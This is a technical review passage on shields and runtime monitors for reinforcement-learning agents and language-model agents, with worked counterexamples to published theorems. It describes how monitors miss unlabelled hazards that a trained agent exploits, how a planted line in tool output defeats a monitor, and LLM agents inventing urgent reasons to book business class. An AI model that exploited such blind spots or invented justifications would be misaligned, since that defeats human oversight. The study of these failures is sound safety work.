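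- In exact mode, the transition probabilities are known and the program computes the risks before training. The agent has to learn only the rewards.
- In model-based mode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from counts. The shield computes the risk over the next H steps from the estimates, either exactly or by simulating many runs, and subtracts a margin ε′ from the limit to allow for errors.
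- In model-free mode, the agent keeps no model and learns the H-step risk directly, with an update similar to those that learn the value of an action.

The last two modes assume that any action with a total risk of at least ε_t also has a risk of at least ε_t within H steps. This is reasonable for a car that is already too close to an obstacle to stop, since it will crash soon, but not for risks that build up slowly. If every step carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of failure, the agent will eventually fail, but its risk over ten steps is only about 0.001.

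Because the monitor is known in every mode, the agent can use each observation to learn about all the monitor's states. When a robot drives from the corridor into the ward, the program can work out how the monitor would have responded to the same movement from each state, and update the values for all of them. In a test on one rule with memory, the model-free agent learned more slowly without this technique and ended with a low probability of safety.

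### Risk that the backup policy takes

RECREG's main theorem bounds the probability of failure over a whole run by ε for any task policy, provided that b is below ε at the start and the step-wise limits add up to at most ε. The proof in the appendix splits the run at the last step t at which the shield accepted a proposal. From then on only the backup policy acts, so the remaining risk is below ε_t. For the steps before t, the proof adds up ε₀ to ε_{t−1}.

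That sum does not fully account for the backup policy's risk. The limit ε_t bounds only the risk of proposals the shield accepts. When the shield rejects a proposal, the backup policy acts, and the risk of its action may exceed ε_t.

A two-step environment shows that the theorem is false as stated. Let ε be 0.1, with limits from the series above. In the starting state, every action fails with probability 0.09 and otherwise leads to a corridor. In the corridor, one action is safe and another fails with probability 0.015. No failure is possible after the corridor.

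| Step | Limit | Risk of the proposed action | Who acts | Risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0608 | 0.09 | backup policy | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.0152 | 0.015 | task policy | 0.015 |

The backup policy would take the safe action in the corridor, so b is 0.09 at the start, below ε as the theorem requires. But the total risk is 1 − 0.91 × 0.985, or 0.104. If actions just below the limit are available at every later step in the corridor, the total approaches 0.125. In general, when ε is small, a starting backup risk of 0.9ε followed by accepted risks that add up to 0.39ε gives a total of nearly 1.29ε.

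A correct bound comes from following b(s) along the run. When the backup policy acts, b stays the same on average, by definition. When the shield accepts a proposal, the average value of b after the step is below ε_t, so b has risen by less than ε_t. Since b equals 1 once the agent has failed,

probability of failure ≤ b(s₀) + ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + …

Under the theorem's conditions this is less than 2ε. Choosing limits that add up to ε − b(s₀) repairs the theorem. If the backup policy is perfectly safe from the start, the theorem is correct as stated. All of this assumes the backup policy doesn't change during the run.

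A second problem concerns a rule that Goodall and Belardinelli describe for practical use. Equal limits of ε/T are usually too cautious, so the shield instead keeps a running budget that starts at ε. After each step, it subtracts only the immediate risk of a violation and adjusts the remainder to account for the agent's survival. In the earlier four-step example, where every failure is immediate, this leaves the same budget as ProbShield.

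The rule fails when a violation happens after the action that causes it. Suppose a contaminated robot has a 9 per cent chance of slipping onto the walkway each time it drives past. The violation comes a step later, at the ward door, so the immediate risk of driving past is zero and a budget of 0.1 stays at 0.1. The shield therefore accepts every further pass, and after four passes the chance that the robot has slipped onto the walkway is 31 per cent. ProbShield prevents this by reserving part of the budget for the branch that leads to the walkway, which leaves only 0.011 if the robot gets past.

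### A million visits to every action

In exact mode, the corrected bound applies from the first episode. In model-based mode, a second theorem states when the estimated probabilities are accurate enough. The agent must have tried every action in every state a number of times on the order of

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the allowed probability that the estimates are wrong. With H = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, the first factor alone is a million.

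The experiments fell far short of this condition. On their smallest grid, which has 81 states and five actions, H was 2 and ε′ was 0.0005, so the first factor is 16 million. Trying each of the 405 state-action pairs that many times would take 6.5 billion steps, or about two months at 1,300 steps a second, the highest speed the paper reports for this mode. The runs took between a few minutes and several hours. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and moves on a grid have only a handful of possible results, so the estimates probably became useful much earlier, though no theorem establishes when.

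A larger ε′ reduces the number of visits, but the shield accepts nothing once the limit ε_t falls below ε′. For the series with ε = 0.05, this happens at the eighth step if ε′ = 0.0005.

Until the counts are high enough, the agent has no guarantee. The convergence proof starts the backup policy's cost estimates at zero, so every untried action looks perfectly safe and the agent discovers a dangerous one by taking it.

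The theorem's condition also covers the actions that the shield is meant to block. If an action fails half the time, trying it a million times means about 500,000 failures. A working shield would stop the agent long before that, so the count would never reach the required number. The convergence theorem for all three modes has the same problem, because its proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

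Safety alone doesn't require so many trials of dangerous actions. The shield needs accurate estimates only for the actions it accepts and those the backup policy takes, and it could treat every other action as a failure until it is shown to be safe. But then an agent that starts with no data would have no permitted actions. However good its estimation method, it still needs prior knowledge to identify safe untried actions, such as a safe starting region together with smoothness or a list of possible outcomes.

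### Results in small environments

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the two learning modes on nine combinations of environment and rule. One environment is a data buffer that must never run empty. The others are slippery grids with lava or bombs, and a small Pac-Man game with 8,124 states. Some rules depend on earlier events. On the larger bomb grid, for example, an agent that touches a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for two. The table gives the share of the last 100 training episodes that were safe, averaged over ten runs.

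| Task | Required | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data buffer | 0.96 | 0.961 | 0.985 |
| Bridge over lava | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Bridge over lava, second version | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| Small bomb grid, avoid bombs | 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| Small bomb grid, rule with memory | 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Large bomb grid, avoid bombs | 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Large bomb grid, rule with memory | 0.99 | 0.978 | 0.967 |
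| Large bomb grid, medic rule | 0.99 | 0.979 | 0.996 |
| Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.894 | 0.984 |

The paper concludes that both modes meet the requirement in almost all cases. In its table, each mode falls short in four of the nine, though several shortfalls are within the measurement error. The requirement for the large bomb grid is also uncertain, because the description of that environment gives it as 0.975. With that figure, the model-free mode falls short only in Pac-Man. The table covers only the last 100 episodes, so it gives little information about how many failures the agents needed to reach these results.

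In Pac-Man, when the model was known (exact mode), the agent was safe in 99.7 per cent of episodes and earned a reward of 0.995 out of a possible 1. The model-based agent was almost as safe but earned only 0.063, which means it hardly ever collected the food. The model-free agent earned 0.912, but the ghost caught it in about one episode in ten.

They also compared exact mode with ProbShield, which needs the same knowledge of the transition probabilities.

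| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | ProbShield: safety | RECREG: reward | ProbShield: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data buffer | 0.96 | 0.951 | 0.990 | −21.4 | −26.0 |
| Bridge over lava | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.933 |
| Large bomb grid, medic rule | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 26.3 | 19.0 |
| Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks, but its measured safety on the data buffer task was 0.951, below the required 0.96. The standard error is 0.009, so the shortfall may be chance, and the paper describes the constraint as satisfied up to empirical error. The running budget may also be the cause, because a nearly empty buffer resembles the robot on the walkway in that the risky decision comes some steps before the failure. The paper's list of settings gives the step-wise limit only as "variable", so we can't tell from the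 results which explanation is right. The convergence theorem also doesn't cover the buffer task, since it requires non-negative rewards and the task gives a reward of −1 for every fast refill.

ProbShield earned lower rewards than RECREG, although its safety condition isn't inherently stricter. In theory, ProbShield's best policy is the best of all policies that respect the overall limit, whereas RECREG's is the best only under the step-wise limits. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the lower rewards to ProbShield's larger set of choices, since the agent must pick a risk level for every possible next state. The two methods also used different learners, a neural network for ProbShield and a table of values for RECREG. The settings list a starting risk bound of 0.01 for ProbShield. If that bound applied to the buffer and the bridge, ProbShield had to meet a much tighter limit there than RECREG's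 0.04 and 0.05.

### Learning from images

For tasks with too many states for a table, RECREG uses DreamerV3, a learning system that trains its policies inside a neural world model. Before each action, the program simulates 512 continuations, each 30 or 50 steps long, in which the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. It rejects the action if the estimated probability of a violation is above 0.01, or about five of the 512 continuations.

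The main test was the submarine game Seaquest, with two separate rules. Under the first, the agent may surface only with a rescued diver on board and must not run out of oxygen or be hit by enemies. The second requires the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The table gives averages over five runs, with violation rates in units of 1 in 10,000.

| Method | First rule: score | First rule: violations | Second rule: score | Second rule: violations |
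|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without protection | 2,440 | 5.30 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty | 706 | 9.83 | 580 | 1.86 |
| Approximate model-based shielding | 2,350 | 4.20 | 2,480 | 2.00 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.43 | 2,700 | 2.52 |

RECREG had the highest score under both rules and slightly more violations than approximate model-based shielding. The first rule is a weak test of safety because it largely describes good play, and the unprotected agent followed it nearly as well. On three simulated driving tasks with camera images, the two shielding methods performed almost identically. Both had far fewer violations than the unprotected agent but earned less reward. On the hardest task, RECREG earned 7.9 and the unprotected agent earned 20.6.

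None of these runs has a guarantee. The limit was 0.01 at every step, and episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps in the driving tasks and 27,000 in Seaquest. Over a full-length episode, the limits add up to 10 and 270, but a bound on a probability is informative only if it is below 1. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that choosing the limit freely gives up the formal guarantee. The simulated check is also much coarser than their theory requires. Even with an accurate world model, their formula requires more than 100,000 simulated runs per decision for an error of at most 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence.

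## When the failure labels or the state are wrong

Even with an exact model, a shield protects an agent only from labelled failures, because every guarantee described so far is about labelled traces. If a contaminated robot enters the ward and the labelling function leaves out "ward", the monitor automaton stays in "contaminated". It has read no bad prefix, so the shield does not intervene. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a shield that can keep a vehicle out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the vehicle's camera-based vision system classifies an object correctly.

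### How one missing label can cause a failure in every episode

The share of wrong labels is a poor guide to the harm they do. Suppose a delivery robot chooses one of 100 corridors in each episode. Ten of them are short cuts through operating theatres, which the robot must never enter. A short cut earns a reward of 2 and any other corridor earns 1, with no penalty for entering a theatre. A shield blocks every corridor labelled "theatre", but one of the ten lacks that label, so the labelling function mislabels 1 per cent of the corridors.

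| Robot | Episodes with a real failure, no shield | Episodes with a real failure, shield |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, chooses at random | 10% | 1.1% |
| Trained, chooses the highest reward | 100% | 100% |

The shield removes most of the danger for the untrained robot. The trained robot has learned that the unlabelled theatre corridor is the only open one that still earns 2, so it takes that corridor every time. The monitor reports no violations throughout. If theatres earned less than other corridors, training would instead lead the robot away from the unlabelled one.

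In general,

Pr(real failure) ≤ Pr(labelled failure) + Pr(the run enters a hazard that has no label).

A shield limits only the first term. The second term depends on the policy, and therefore on what the reward encourages, so testing the labelling function on randomly chosen states doesn't bound it. The second term also grows with the number of hazards. If a building has 100 theatres and each independently lacks its label with probability 0.01, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is unlabelled and therefore open to the robot.

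The same figure applies if the labels come from a camera that misses a theatre on one look in a hundred, independently each time. A robot that tries to enter 100 times then gets in with probability 0.63, and a learner that isn't penalised for blocked actions may well keep trying.

### Shields for agents that cannot see the whole state

The agent may also be unsure of the label because it cannot tell which state it is in. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent receives an observation z, which has probability O(z | s) in state s, but never sees s. If it knew all the probabilities, it could work out from its history how likely each state is.

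Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built shields that don't need the probabilities. Their program tracks only the belief support B, the set of states the agent could be in. After action a and observation z, the new set is

B′ = {s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0}.

Knowing the belief support, the set of states the agent might be in, is enough for absolute safety, because absolute safety doesn't depend on how likely a failure is. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still stay safe from every belief support that may follow.

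Suppose a contaminated robot has to turn at one of two junctions that look the same. At the first, left leads to the disinfection station and right to the walkway. At the second, the directions are reversed. Each junction is in the safe set because it has a safe turn, but a robot that doesn't know which junction it is at has no turn that is safe at both. If it can first read a sign that identifies the junction, it can choose the safe turn. The shield therefore has to classify sets of possible states, and n states form up to 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets.

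To build the shield, engineers must know which transitions are possible and which observations each state can produce. Extra transitions in the model do no harm if the agent only has to avoid failures. But Carr and colleagues also require the agent to reach a goal with probability 1, which requires the exact transition graph, because otherwise the shield might rely on a route that doesn't exist. The guarantee also fails if a faulty sensor gives a reading that the model rules out in the true state, because that state then drops out of B.

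They tested the shields on six grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps from an uncertain position or evading a faster robot with a limited range of vision. The table gives violations per 5,000 episodes for REINFORCE, a standard policy-learning algorithm, averaged over the six tasks. Each episode can have at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
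|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the gradual version, the program applied the shield with a probability that fell slowly to zero, so the agent began to receive penalties while it still had some protection. The agent learned to avoid most of what the shield had blocked, but without the shield it has no guarantee of safety.

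Giving the agent the belief support without a shield made learning faster on some tasks but did not prevent violations. The belief support only summarises the past, so the agent still had to learn which actions were dangerous by taking them. In the maze, a random unshielded policy crashed after about 12 steps, while a random shielded one reached the goal after about 47. The shield helped little on the evasion task, where it mostly blocked collisions that were already very unlikely, and a random shielded policy still reached the goal in only 8 per cent of episodes.

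These models are small (the evasion task has 4,232 states), and deciding exactly whether a safe policy exists can take time exponential in the number of states. Könighofer and colleagues' 2025 overview still describes computing policies for POMDPs as hard or even undecidable. The way around this is to permit only some of the safe actions, which keeps the guarantee but makes the shield more restrictive. The overview cites Carr and colleagues as evidence that such shields are possible for non-trivial examples.

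### Labels with a degree of certainty

A belief support treats every possible state alike, but labels from a camera often come with a confidence. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) gives each state s a probability Λ(s, l) of carrying the set of labels l. For example, a self-driving car might label what it sees "pedestrian" with probability 0.9. At each step, a monitor automaton reads a set of labels drawn from these probabilities.

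The monitor replaces the ordinary reward with a penalty whenever it is in a violation state, but it doesn't block anything. The agent therefore needs no model of the dynamics, but it has to commit some violations to learn. Omi and colleagues reduce the number of violations by starting with simple rules and relaxing them in stages, using the values learned under one rule as the starting point for the next. In a grid based on Minecraft, the first rules forbid all contact with lava and monsters. A later rule permits crossing lava once the agent has collected wood and taken it to a workbench, where it could build a bridge.

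According to one theorem, if a safe policy exists and the penalty is lower than the ordinary reward, the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest probability of avoiding a violation. This condition is too weak. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Another has a 0.01 probability of causing a violation, after which the reward is 0 at every step. Otherwise, it gives a reward of 2 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe action has an expected return of 10 and the risky one 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, so the policy with the highest expected return takes the risk. A heavier penalty would make the safe action better here, but for any fixed penalty, the risky action would still have the higher expected return if the probability of a violation were small enough.

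Uncertain labels do more damage when the rule depends on earlier events. After a false "workbench" label, the monitor wrongly allows the agent to cross lava for the rest of the run. Under the ward rule, if a contaminated robot spends 50 steps in the corridor and a sensor wrongly reports "disinfect" on 1 per cent of steps, the monitor has about a 40 per cent chance of having returned to "clean" by the end.

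A stricter design would treat the monitor's state as hidden and track every monitor state that could be correct, as Carr and colleagues do for the environment's state. But if any "disinfect" label could be false, the robot could never enter the ward again after touching waste. The design is useful only if some labels are certain, for example because a switch inside the disinfection station confirms that the robot was there.

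In the Minecraft-like grid, agents trained in stages earned about as much reward as an ordinary learner and had fewer violations than agents given only the final rule. The ordinary learner had orders of magnitude more violations. In a version of the shooting game Doom played from camera images, the staged method had the fewest violations of the four methods tested. Omi and colleagues also used staged rules as the reward for training GPT-2, a small language model, to correct queries that search code for security flaws. When trained with only the final rule, GPT-2 earned no meaningful reward. A wrong query harms nobody during training, so this experiment tests only whether stages help learning.

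### Monitors for agents built on language models

A language-model agent calls tools to do things like search for flights, run code or transfer money, and reads the text they return. Nobody can list all the states of such an environment, so engineers choose a few facts to extract from the tool calls and the returned text. These facts are the labels, and the monitor receives only these facts about the situation. Most of these monitors check models that have finished training, but the models still try out actions whose consequences may be irreversible.

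*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, a check and a response. A bank transfer triggers one rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, prompts the user to confirm. Each check is a small program. For example, one that recognises destructive commands may look for the command that deletes files.

Handwritten rules were tested on three kinds of agent. With the rules in place, a simulated household robot carried out no hazardous instructions, whereas before it had completed up to 79 per cent of them in some categories. Its success on harmless tasks fell only from 59 to 54 per cent. A driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. A coding agent tried to run code for 422 risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of the programs. Of the other 89, 58 came from two categories in which the code did not contain the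 requested flaw, and 22 could leak secrets through side channels.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results measure how well the rules catch anticipated hazards. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household robot, 96 per cent of the alarms were correct, but the rules caught only 71 per cent of the hazards and left the other 29 per cent unlabelled, as in the theatre example.

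AgentSpec checks the action about to happen, so an alarm may come too late to prevent harm. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, adds a forecast. It describes each situation by a short list of yes-or-no facts and counts how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. It uses these counts to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes by stopping the agent or adding a warning to its prompt. The table gives the results for a household robot controlled by a language model.

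| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

With the strictest setting, 87 per cent of runs ended with neither an unsafe event nor a completed task. Warnings preserved far more of the agent's usefulness, but the agent could ignore them. In tests on a driving system that doesn't use a language model, ProbGuard predicted violations up to 38.7 seconds ahead with θ at 0.7, but it also raised an alarm in every safe run, so the long lead has little value. With θ at 0.3, it raised no false alarms and predicted violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead, though in one scenario the lead was only 0.01 seconds.

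In one ProbGuard example, a robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The state records only whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. It leaves out how long the robot has been away, so ProbGuard assigns the same risk after one minute as after nine.

Wang, Wei and colleagues give a PAC guarantee for the forecast, but it doesn't cover errors caused by a poor choice of facts. For the household tasks, the guarantee also requires between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs, but they used 30 for each task.

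*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the shield construction itself to tool calls. A language model translates a company manual into temporal logic, and a program solves the resulting game between the agent and its environment. One rule from a travel manual forbids booking a route until the agent has checked the distance. It has the same form as the ward rule and is written with weak until. The shield tracks each route separately, so checking one doesn't permit a booking on another. Because every session ends, the shield can also enforce duties such as "eventually make the booking". It refuses the call that ends the session while a duty is open, up to a preset number of calls.

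The tools often return ordinary prose, so a second language model reads it and assigns a label from a short list. This second model also extracts facts from the user's request. Unshielded agents often invented an urgent reason to book business class, but MENTOR takes the reason from the request, so the agent cannot create the label that would permit its own action.

Anand and colleagues counted a task as solved only if all five attempts passed the benchmark's checks. On airline tasks, the shield raised the share GPT-5.4 mini solved from 34 to 61 per cent. On retail tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5's share rose from 23 to 26 per cent, which is within the measurement error. Although the game is exact, Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling model adds variability and that the rules are not guaranteed to be translated correctly. The shield does not check what the agent writes to people, so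 a false statement to a customer gets no label. *AgentLTL* (2026) avoids the translation step by having people write the rules directly in terms of tool calls and their recorded responses.

Records of what agents do often lack the facts needed to check a rule. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran a temporal-logic monitor on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. Their rules required an approval before actions such as payments, but the recordings contained no approvals, so the monitor could only react to the type of action. It raised an alarm in 70 per cent of successful attacks and in 29 per cent of harmless sessions.

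Rules about where information came from, such as a payee's details, distinguished attacks better. But an attacker could write into the text that the monitor relied on, and a single planted line defeated a simple check in 94 to 99 per cent of the sessions that the check would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues prevented this by accepting a payee only if the record showed which lookup had produced the details. The earlier calculations assume random label errors, which are less harmful than an attacker's because an attacker produces errors where they do the most damage.

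### Accidents during training and wrong objectives

All these methods start from failures that engineers have defined, and they work regardless of the agent's objective. If the failure labels are complete, a shield therefore also restrains an agent that has learned the wrong objective, but it doesn't correct the objective. In 2020, alignment researchers disagreed about whether safe exploration should include the problem of agents learning the wrong objective.

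Safe exploration usually means that the agent avoids accidents while it learns, and the engineer decides what counts as an accident. One objection is that "accident" is unclear once an agent has goals of its own. If an accident is something the agent didn't intend, then avoiding accidents is just competence, and a more capable agent will do it anyway. On this view, research on safe exploration is about the experiments that a training algorithm imposes on the agent from outside, such as random actions, which can reduce reward in the current episode to improve later ones.

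Exploration can also make an agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit, and learns to look for arrows. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, exploring to reach its goal makes the agent better at finding arrows, but gives it no reason to test whether the exit was the real target. It may never hit a wall or fall into a trap, so a monitor for those failures would not flag anything.

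Defenders of the usual meaning replied that it suits existing systems. Engineers training a self-driving car want no collisions during training, and they can use their own knowledge to prevent them. Benchmarks measure this by counting violations throughout training. The defenders argued that an agent that explores too little to discover its objective is wrong has a separate problem, and that using one name for both causes confusion. The critics accepted that the second problem could have another name, but maintained that it needs work of its own.

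Another reply questioned the distinction between exploration imposed by the algorithm and exploration chosen by the agent. That distinction depends on dividing training into episodes, and people learn without episodes. If future agents learn continuously, the two kinds of exploration may merge. The critics agreed, but a defender of the usual meaning answered that exploration the training process rewards would still differ from exploration it doesn't reward.
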